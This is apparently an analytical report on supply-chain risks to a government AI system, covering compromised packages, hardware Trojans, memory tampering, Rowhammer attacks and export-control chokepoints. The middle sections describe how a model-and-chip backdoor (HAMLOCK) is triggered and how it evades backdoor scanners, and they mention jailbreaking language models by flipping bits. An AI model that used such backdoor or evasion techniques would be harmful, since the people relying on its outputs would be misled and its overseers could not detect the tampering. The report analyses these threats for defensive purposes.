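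A digital signature lets users check that a package came from the holder of a particular key or from a particular pipeline. A reproducible build lets anyone rebuild the package from its public source code and get an identical file. If the files differ, the package contains something that didn't come from that source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) identifies such mismatches as a risk. Both LiteLLM attacks involved one, because the malicious code was never in the project's official source.

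| Defence | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed credentials at once | Might have prevented the attack on Trivy | Would have blocked the attacker's way in |
| Pinning Trivy by hash in LiteLLM's pipeline | Would have helped if the malicious Trivy ran there | No effect |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have left no lasting PyPI credential to steal | Already in use, but the attacker ran the pipeline itself |
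| Checking signatures | Could have shown that the package bypassed the pipeline | No effect, because the pipeline signed the package |
| Reproducible builds | Could have exposed the added code | Could have exposed the added code |
| Lock files on users' machines | Protected users who kept an older version | Protected users who kept an older version |
| A three-day cooldown | Would have protected users | Would have protected users |
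| Safer model formats | No effect | No effect |

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made installation escaped the March attack because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it, which is some evidence that pinning works. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, which leaves no long-term key to steal. That probably would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker used the real pipeline.

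Reproducible builds would help only if someone rebuilt each release promptly and users waited for the result. They would not reveal malicious code that an attacker added to the public source.

Waiting can leave users exposed, because a new version may fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. PyPI therefore advises users to let urgent security fixes bypass the cooldown. Cooldowns also depend on somebody examining new versions during the delay. McMahon found the March malware because it ran on his computer. If everyone had waited three days, the discovery would have depended on researchers who scan new packages.

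For the translation system, the contractor could keep an internal copy of every approved package and of the model, each with its hash, and install only from those copies. A malicious release would then reach the ministry only if the contractor approved it. The contractor should also keep credentials for the ministry's other systems off the machine that tests updates, so that a malicious package running there would have few credentials to steal.

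## Tampered chips, firmware and memory

Once the contractor has checked a model file's hash, the ministry knows that the file on disk is the approved one. But to run the model, a program copies its weights into the memory of an accelerator, the specialised chip (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) that does the multiplications. If somebody has altered the chip, the firmware around it or the contents of its memory, the approved model can give answers it would not give on an unaltered machine.

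### From design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia designs an accelerator with other companies' software and licenses some ready-made circuit blocks from outside vendors. A foundry, often in another country, prints the circuits on silicon. A packaging plant joins the silicon to its memory. A server maker then mounts several accelerators in a machine, beside smaller computers with their own firmware, and ships it to the data centre.

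| Stage | Who could alter it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An employee, or a vendor of circuitry or design software | Access to the design files, and a change that reviewers miss |
| Foundry | Staff who prepare the layout for printing | The skill to fit a working circuit into somebody else's design |
| Packaging | Staff at the plant | An extra or substitute part that passes the final tests |
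| Server assembly | The board maker or a firmware supplier | An added component or altered firmware |
| Shipping | Anyone who can open the crate | Time alone with the machine, and a way to reseal it |
| Operation | Data-centre staff, or another customer | An administrator's access, or time on a shared chip |

An attacker who alters a chip's layout at the foundry compromises every chip made from it, including those that go to researchers who might examine them. Someone who intercepts a shipment can target a particular ministry's machines, but can't easily change the silicon inside a sealed chip package and would probably alter the firmware instead.

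A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during its design or manufacture. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes one that researchers at the University of Florida hid in a small block of encryption circuitry. When three particular bytes arrived in a row, the Trojan began leaking the secret key through a status light. A simulated test that ran random data for a million clock cycles would have about a 6 percent chance of setting it off. A finished chip running a billion cycles a second would set it off about 60 times a second on random data, so a real attacker would need a longer trigger.

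The researchers' checking program, VeriChat, detected that the block contained more memory elements than it needed. But the researchers had planted the Trojan themselves, and the program had the design file, which buyers of finished accelerators don't get.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

That Trojan would work the same way whether or not the chip ran AI. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (*HAMLOCK*, 2025) designed one that works only with a particular altered model. They split an image classifier's backdoor between the model and the chip, so that the model misbehaves only on the malicious chip.

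A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. In the simplest version of the attack, the researchers changed one neuron in the first layer, which calculates

sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is the brightness of a pixel, each w is a weight and b is a constant. They set the weights to zero everywhere except in one small patch of the image. The sum is then largest when every pixel under a positive weight is as bright as possible and every pixel under a negative weight is as dark as possible, and that pattern, three pixels square, became the trigger. Finally they adjusted b so that the trigger gave a positive sum and ordinary images did not.

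On the chip, one small circuit reads a single bit, the sign of that neuron's output. When the trigger makes the sign positive, another circuit adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class, so the system reports that class. A second version checks the rough size of the outputs of three neurons in different layers and acts only if each one exceeds a preset limit.

The table shows how often the system assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's class. The ranges cover two types of network.

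| Images | Model alone | With the chip, one neuron | With the chip, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Road signs | 0–0.2% | 100% | 96.8–97% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 93.6–96% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 0.1% | 100% | 93–97% |

On ordinary images, the altered models lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Two programs that scan models for backdoors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, found nothing. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that pushes many images into one class, but the altered model has no such pattern without the malicious chip, because it labels triggered images correctly. MNTD looks for statistical signs of tampering, and changes to at most three neurons left too few. Retraining also failed, even when the defender had triggered images with the right labels, because the model already classified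 them correctly and training had nothing to correct. Afterwards, the one-neuron attack still worked every time and the three-neuron attack worked at least 89.5 percent of the time.

A buyer who tests the model and the chip together may still miss the attack. The researchers tried two methods that examine only inputs and answers, and these did little better than guessing, even though the wrong answers were visible in this setup.

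The hardware evidence is weaker. Amgain and colleagues designed a Trojan circuit but do not report manufacturing a chip. They estimate that the Trojan would add at most 0.1 percent to an accelerator's area and 3.4 percent to its power use, and usually far less. They argue that existing hardware tests would miss such a small circuit, but they did not run those tests.

The results are also hard to extend to the ministry's accelerators. The study covered small custom chips for devices such as cars and excluded GPUs. On a custom chip built for one model, each neuron always runs on the same circuit, so the attacker knows where to put the Trojan. A data-centre GPU runs whatever its customers load, large models run across several chips, and the circuit that computes a given neuron may change with the software version or the number of requests. The attacker would have to control the software that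 assigns work to the circuits, and with that control could change the model's answers without a Trojan.

A summary is also harder to corrupt than a label. Raising one score can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but making a summary present an ultimatum as a request means changing several words and keeping the sentence readable. A Trojan that disabled the chip would not need to recognise anything in the model, so in a data centre, disruption seems a more realistic use of a Trojan than manipulation.

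### Changing the weights in a running machine

An attacker can also change a model's weights after the server has loaded them, without altering the chips. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets staff manage the machine remotely. Many in AI data centres also have a data processing unit (DPU), which handles network traffic. A DPU can use direct memory access to read and write the server's memory without involving the main processor.

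In October 2026 Eclypsium, a hardware security company, demonstrated such an attack on an Nvidia platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers altered a model's weights in memory and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on a tampered machine told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign that anything was wrong.

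The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain protections have to be off. Nvidia replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium answered that how well the protections work depends on how customers configure them. CNN consulted two outside experts, who found the research credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. The report gives two examples but no success rate, so it doesn't show how precisely an attacker could steer a model's answers on other subjects.

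No one publishes how often data centres leave the protections off, and attackers may be able to remove some of them. Nvidia's security researchers found that they could use a server's baseboard management controller to rewrite its startup settings and disable Secure Boot, which normally stops unsigned software from loading. Denying the data processing unit all access to memory would have a drawback, because Nvidia's monitoring program DOCA Argus uses the same kind of access to look for intrusions.

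Renting a server adds a risk from earlier customers. Eclypsium found in 2019 that an attacker could leave malicious code in a BMC's firmware, and that the code would still be there after the operating system was reinstalled and the next customer took over the machine. If the ministry suspected that somebody had changed its model in memory, it could restore the weights by reloading the approved file, but code hidden in the firmware could change them again.

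### Flipping bits from a neighbouring program

Someone who can only run an ordinary program on a GPU may be able to change the memory of another program on the same GPU. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes charge leak from the cells in neighbouring rows, and some bits change before the chip next refreshes them. Researchers have used this effect, called Rowhammer, against the memory of ordinary processors for more than a decade.

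*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate GPU. The researchers flipped only eight bits in the parts of an Nvidia A6000's memory that they attacked, with its error correction switched off. Yet a single flip cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percent. One flip can do so much damage because a 16-bit weight has an exponent that sets its rough size. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, far larger than the numbers that the neuron adds to it.

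Such heavy damage would soon attract attention, but an attacker who can choose which bits to flip can be subtler. In *PrisonBreak* (2025), Coalson and colleagues jailbroke language models by flipping at most 25 chosen bits.

Other researchers attacked the page tables, which record where each program's memory is. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, describes an attack called GeForge that corrupted these tables on an RTX 3060 card and then took full control of the host computer. An attacker with that control could alter the model, the documents or the finished summaries without flipping any more bits.

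Nvidia recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. On these cards, ECC stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit per block and detect two, but it may miss three. The early attacks flipped few bits, and rarely two in the same block, so ECC stopped them.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got round ECC by flipping far more bits. They worked out when the memory chip's own defence against Rowhammer acts, and hammered the rows next to their target much harder between those moments. With ECC off, they flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. With ECC on, they caused about one unrepairable error an hour. Each error crashes the GPU, so if recovery takes 0.3 hours, the machine would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. They also took control of the host computer with ECC on.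 Finding suitable memory cells took four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

None of these attacks worked on the tested cards with high-bandwidth memory, which the main data-centre accelerators use, or on those with newer versions of the A6000's type of memory. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. On the published evidence, the ministry would be most exposed if it rented time on an older workstation card shared with strangers.

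### Chips that miscalculate by accident

Some faulty chips make calculation errors without reporting them, even when no one has attacked them. This is called silent data corruption. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook traced missing files to a processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The same core did other calculations correctly.

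Faults that silently corrupt data are rare in any one chip but common in a large data centre. Hochschild and colleagues at Google found a few faulty cores per several thousand machines (*Cores that don't count*, 2021). Wang and colleagues (2023) examined more than a million processors at Alibaba and found such faults in 3.61 of every 10,000. There is less public data on accelerators such as GPUs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six to silent data corruption. Those six exclude any corruption that did not interrupt training.

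Sabotage could pass for a fault of this kind. Engineers normally replace a chip that gives wrong answers, and seldom have a reason to ask whether somebody made it fail. Amgain and colleagues point out that a Trojan could wait for a set number of months or calculations before it acts, so that the failure looks like a random glitch.

The errors offer some evidence of whether a fault is accidental or deliberate. A defective multiplier corrupts numbers regardless of what they mean. It might put a wrong date or a stray word into a summary, but it would be very unlikely to soften one government's threats repeatedly. A saboteur who only wanted the model to work badly could imitate ordinary faults much more closely.

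Running the same report on two machines can show whether an error comes from the chip or the model, but only if the report is one that the chip corrupts. Suppose a chip corrupts two of the ministry's 2,000 daily summaries. If staff reran 20 randomly chosen summaries a day on another machine, they would pick a corrupted one about once every 50 days. They would also have to allow for harmless differences, because different types of chip round numbers differently, which can change a word. The ministry's supplier could keep any faulty chip it finds for examination, at least if the errors affected something important.

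### Reported implants

No one has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit in an AI accelerator. The best-known claim about servers is Bloomberg Businessweek's October 2018 report that Chinese agents had put tiny spy chips on circuit boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards found nothing. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021. But nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, which is a serious gap in the evidence because many organisations had reason to look for them.

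Amgain and colleagues cite a backdoor that researchers found in a military-grade chip in 2012. The chip's manufacturer denied designing any way around its security, and the feature may have been left over from testing. Since the feature was part of the original design, it isn't evidence that a foundry tampered with the chip.

There is better evidence of tampering during shipping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed surveillance implants and sent it on. The equipment was routers, not accelerators, but servers spend days in the same kind of warehouses and could be intercepted in the same way.

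In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American proposals to track chips and claims that the technology to locate them and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. China's suspicion and Nvidia's denial are both weak evidence, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and outsiders can't check a manufacturer's denial.

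The lack of confirmed cases probably reflects how hard it is to tamper with silicon, though intelligence services may not announce the implants they find.

### Location checks and off switches

Chinese officials were reacting to a real proposal. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced accelerators to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method that would help. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that proves its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

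maximum distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the computer that contacted it. A slow network makes a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. To fake the chip's location, a smuggler would have to copy its secret key onto a device in the permitted country.

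A smuggler has the chip in hand and as much time as needed to tamper with it. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher briefly disturbed the power supply of an older Nvidia chip as it started up, then rewrote settings that Nvidia had meant to lock permanently. This raised the card's usable memory from 8 gigabytes to 80. She did not copy a secret key, but a location check also depends on locks that the chip's owner cannot break.

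Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building in a way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile states, and that no such secret control can be kept safely in the right hands. His objection is strong against off switches, because anyone who steals the key that authorizes the shutdown command, or persuades its holder to use it, can stop a working chip. If one key worked on all of a manufacturer's chips, its misuse could stop a ministry's main system and its backup together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

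The objection is much weaker against location checks. A chip that only signs a reply gives a thief no way to stop the chip. The software that handles the messages might still contain a flaw, and the replies reveal where a government keeps its accelerators, a location that an intelligence service may want to hide. But many modern GPUs can already prove their identity, so a location check adds little that an attacker could exploit.

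The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of what it requires differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the committee's version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a press release from the bill's supporters, says it required location verification.

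The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, but the White House had not endorsed it. In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so this requirement was not yet law.

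Nvidia has moved towards tracking its chips on its own initiative, although an industry group to which it belongs had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia said that foreign companies that rent out its accelerators would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' locations for US government audits. If one of those companies owns the ministry's data centre, the ministry may be subject to location checks whatever Congress decides.

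### What inspection and attestation can establish

The most direct way to look for a Trojan is to take a chip apart. Puschner and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which they had made 40 small changes. They found 37. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and current accelerators have far smaller features. The method destroys the chip, so the ministry can't use a chip that has been checked this way. It also needs the original design, and it can't reveal a Trojan that was already in that design.

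Attestation checks the chip in use. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each device. When the device starts, it calculates hashes of its firmware and signs them with the key. The ministry's software then checks that the manufacturer vouches for the key and that the hashes match approved versions. Passing both checks establishes that a genuine device started with approved firmware. But a chip with a Trojan added at the design office or the foundry would also have a genuine key, and its firmware could match the approved versions. Attestation at startup also cannot detect bits that flip afterwards.

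Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption and isolation, so that even the data centre's administrators can't read or change what a customer is running. With its memory protections working, it should block an intruder who tries to reach the model through a BMC or a DPU, but it isn't guaranteed to stop someone who can open the server. In October 2025 *TEE.fail* demonstrated a device, built for under $1,000, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. Attestation keys extracted with the device could make an unprotected machine pass as one running Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel and AMD, whose processors were attacked, consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protections.

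For the translation system, the contractor could ask for a server that only the ministry uses, with ECC and the memory protections switched on, and could check an attestation report every time the model loads. The reports would be more trustworthy if the ministry's own staff controlled the room where the server stood, because people who can open the machine are best placed to forge them.

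## Concentrated production and the cutting off of supplies

Even if its server is untampered and in a guarded room, the ministry depends on whoever can sell it the next one. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few producers that one of them, or its government, can deny others what that stage produces. Making an accelerator involves several chokepoints, and a government that controls one can cut off a customer without tampering with anything.

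### Where few producers remain

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The next best are immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water to sharpen the pattern. ASML has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion machines, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

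The same article cites a forecast from June 2026 that China would not produce immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A month later, a state-backed Chinese company was reported to have begun mass production. The News International's *China reaches major milestone as domestic DUV chip tools enter mass production* puts expected output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and says the machines still lag in performance and reliability. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130. Given that gap, the forecast could still be right about commercial scale. China's EUV prototype has not made any chips, so a substitute for ASML's best machines is probably many years away.

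Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). For 2025, Focus Taiwan gives TSMC 69.9 percent and Samsung, in second place, 7.2 percent. These figures include older types of chip, and TSMC's share of accelerators is probably higher. Intel and Samsung sell chips made with comparably advanced processes, but TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) describes a shortage of leading-edge capacity. A designer that switched foundries would also have to adapt its chip to the new foundry's process, so moving a large order would probably take two years or more.

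Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers. Samsung has 38 percent of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 29 percent and the American company Micron 21 percent, according to the Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). China's CXMT has 9 percent, but its growth has come from ordinary DRAM. SK hynix shipped the most HBM as of the second quarter, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). If one of the three large makers stopped production, the others could not quickly fill the gap, because their main new plants will not open until 2028.

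Packaging is concentrated too. Zeng (2026), of the research company IDC, reports that firms based in Taiwan and China have over 70 percent of the market for outsourced packaging and testing, though that market includes much simpler work than the advanced packaging that accelerators need. TSMC also packages accelerators itself, so a customer that lost TSMC could lose chip manufacturing and packaging at once. Another company would probably need a year or two to build and test a replacement packaging line.

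Production of some raw materials is even more concentrated. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates for 2025 in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), a weaker source, puts China's share at 91 percent of rare-earth refining and 94 percent of magnet production. New refineries would probably take several years to build. Chip plants also need helium for cooling. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium in 2025, and other producers can replace only part of that within months.

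### When a central position gives a state power

Keohane and Nye mostly examined dependence between pairs of countries, and expected the imbalances in global networks to shrink over time. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that these imbalances tend to grow. Companies prefer to deal with whoever already has the most customers, because it is cheaper or works better, so trade concentrates in a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage.

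To use a hub against other countries, a state needs physical or legal authority over it, and if the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to cooperate. The state also needs laws and agencies that can make companies obey. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a network based in Belgium that banks use to send payment instructions. The European Union had authority over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could act against a country only when its members agreed unanimously. The theory does not apply to markets with many suppliers, because they have no hub to control, and Farrell and Newman give oil as an example.

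The main objection is that using this power drives others to develop alternatives. Farrell and Newman accept much of this. After the United States cut off the supply of American parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think the United States would lose most if its allies left, because allies control some of the hubs or could build their own.

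The objection matters less the longer the building takes, because a threat that will stop working in ten years can still be enough to win a six-month dispute.

### American controls on chips and tools

The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and extended its controls to China's whole chip industry in October 2022. For Nvidia's accelerators, the United States meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, because Nvidia is American and the Commerce Department already ran a licensing system. But it needed Dutch cooperation to keep EUV machines out of China.

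The controls have limited sales of the most advanced chips for four years but never stopped them completely. In early 2026 the US government licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, as Brackett notes, and smugglers brought in other chips. Chinese companies also rented accelerators in Southeast Asian data centres, which was often easier than obtaining the chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, projects that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

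In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed if their use changes.

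The rule also creates a panopticon effect, because suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to say, the Commerce Department presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face limits on future supplies. A foreign ministry that rents from such an operator could therefore lose access to new chips because of another customer.

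Brackett concludes that the controls have slowed China's AI industry without crippling it. As the objection predicts, China found ways around them. It was quick to rent foreign chips, but it took years to reproduce ASML's older machines and still cannot reproduce the newest ones. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced Chinese-made chip when it appeared in late 2025, but Kwang and Lee cite an assessment that it performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship phone.

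### Chinese controls on minerals

China introduced export licences for gallium, germanium and antimony between August 2023 and September 2024. In December 2024 it banned sales of all three to the United States, in apparent retaliation for wider American chip controls. The ban lasted 11 months. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that it caused shortages, which some companies avoided by routing shipments through third countries. The article gives no tonnages, so the size of the shortfall is unclear.

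China also restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and other products, in April 2025. It widened those controls in October and suspended the additions a month later as part of a trade truce. The Straits Times says the controls helped pressure Washington to back down in the trade war.

China can still restrict exports under the truce. It has suspended its ban on the three metals only until 27 January 2027, and exporters still need licences. An analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says the separate ban on sales to the US military remains in force.

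China meets both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, since the refineries are on its territory and it has a licensing system. But Keohane and Nye's idea of mutual dependence also fits well, because China can withhold metals and the United States can withhold chips. When the United States tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of the metals ban eight days later.

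The threat has proved more durable than the ban. Companies can reroute small shipments of metal fairly quickly, but building a rival refining industry takes much longer. President Trump said in November that the United States would catch up with China in rare earths within 10 months, but Freedom Bunker considers that timeline too optimistic.

### One chipmaker, two governments

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other electronics. It printed the chips in Europe on silicon discs called wafers, then sent the wafers to China for packaging. About 70 percent of its shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

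In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, citing economic security. China responded on 4 October by stopping exports of the company's finished chips, and eased the restriction in early November (Jacobs, *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*). About a month without exports was enough to disrupt car production around the world (Reuters, *China warns of global chip shortages as Nexperia dispute escalates again*, 2026).

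The Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026) reports that Nexperia's Chinese unit had started making several types of chip from other wafers by March 2026. By September the unit had largely rebuilt its supply chain. Meanwhile, the Dutch side was expanding its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines. Wingtech's chairwoman said in The Business Times' *Europe and China's feud over chips is reaching a breaking point* that the Dutch side wanted 90 percent of its capacity outside China by mid-2026.

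In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and others over the separate Chinese supply chain, and Wingtech rejected the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

Nexperia is the best evidence for the objection. Each government controlled one stage of production and could stop the other's work for a time, but within a year both halves of the company had made substantial progress in replacing each other. They could do so because many companies know how to make simple chips. A buyer of advanced accelerators would take much longer to adapt. Even with simple chips, the loss of a few cheap parts stopped car factories that had no tested replacement ready.

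### Helium and the Iran war

Chip plants use helium to cool wafers, find leaks and carry other gases. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* says that helium has no viable substitute for these jobs. At the start of March 2026, Iranian attacks stopped production at Ras Laffan in Qatar, while the war closed the Strait of Hormuz to most Western shipping. Together, the shutdown and the closure removed roughly 30 percent of the world's helium supply.

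Asian chipmakers relied heavily on supplies from Qatar. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea bought nearly 65 percent of its helium from Qatar. Prices for immediate delivery more than doubled. *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* (Hindustan Times) reports that one large American supplier told a customer to expect at most half its normal amount.

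The chipmakers seem to have avoided a general stoppage. Jacobs reports in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* that the memory maker SK hynix said it had enough stock and other suppliers, and that TSMC expected no significant effect in the short term. Combined revenue at the ten largest foundries rose 11.5 percent to a record in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Higher prices could explain some of that increase, but DRAM shipments also grew in the third quarter.

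Qatar's helium supply was still faltering in July, more than four months after the attacks. By then the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Qatar has said that repairing the damage, which cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent, could take up to five years.

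The war also halted Qatar's exports of natural gas, from which producers extract helium. Taiwan and South Korea burn imported gas to generate much of their electricity, so the closure of one strait threatened both the helium and the power that their chip plants need. The effect on helium is much better documented than any effect on the plants' power supply.

Iran didn't control the helium trade in Farrell and Newman's sense. It had no legal authority over Qatar's plant, and a damaged plant can't resume supplies to a customer that gives in. Closing a strait to some countries' ships is more selective than damaging a plant and gives the state that closes it more to bargain with.

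Asian chipmakers escaped their dependence on Qatari helium partly by relying more on helium from the United States. That may be safer for American allies during a war in the Middle East. But the United States has the export-control agencies that Farrell and Newman's second condition requires, and it could use them to restrict helium exports.

### Growth and operation

A chip plant that runs out of helium has to stop the work that needs it, but a data centre that can't buy new accelerators can keep using its old ones. A cutoff would therefore limit the data centre's growth long before it interrupted service.

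Suppose two rival states each have 100,000 accelerators. One can't buy any more and loses 9 percent of its remaining accelerators each year, while the other doubles its total every year. The first state's ministries need 60,000 accelerators today, and that number grows by 30 percent a year. All these rates are assumptions.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State without supply | 100,000 | 91,000 | about 83,000 |
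| Rival | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Needed by the first state's ministries | 60,000 | 78,000 | about 101,000 |

After two years the rival has nearly five times as many accelerators as the first state. If the first state had kept doubling its stock too, it would also have 400,000, which is 317,000 more than it has. Failed chips account for only about 17,000 of that difference, and the rest are chips it never received. Its disadvantage is probably larger than this gap in numbers, because the rival's newer chips would be faster.

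The ministries' existing services hold up much better, and run short of accelerators only after about 17 months. If their needs stayed at 60,000 accelerators, they would have enough for almost five and a half years. But a state that already used every accelerator would have to cut something as soon as the first ones failed.

Whether falling behind other countries in computing power matters depends on what a state uses its AI systems for. A foreign ministry's translations don't get worse when another country has more chips, but a cyber-defence agency is at greater risk if a rival has five times its computing power, because the rival can search the agency's software for flaws far more intensively.

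For the same reason, export controls can look like a failure for years. A visitor to a Chinese data centre in 2023 would have seen machines running normally. The effect would have been that Chinese companies trained models later, or made them smaller, than they would have with more chips.

### Shortage and denial

Buyers can also go without chips when nobody is trying to cut them off. ITHome's *三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports that revenue from DRAM, a type of memory chip, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. It attributes the market's growth mainly to higher prices, and shipments rose only about 4 percent from the previous quarter. It also reports a forecast that the main new plants will not start production until 2028.

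Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, is also scarce. UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Kioxia, a Japanese maker, has already allocated all its capacity for 2027. A ministry without a long-term contract might have to wait for supplies, even if its country has friendly relations with Japan.

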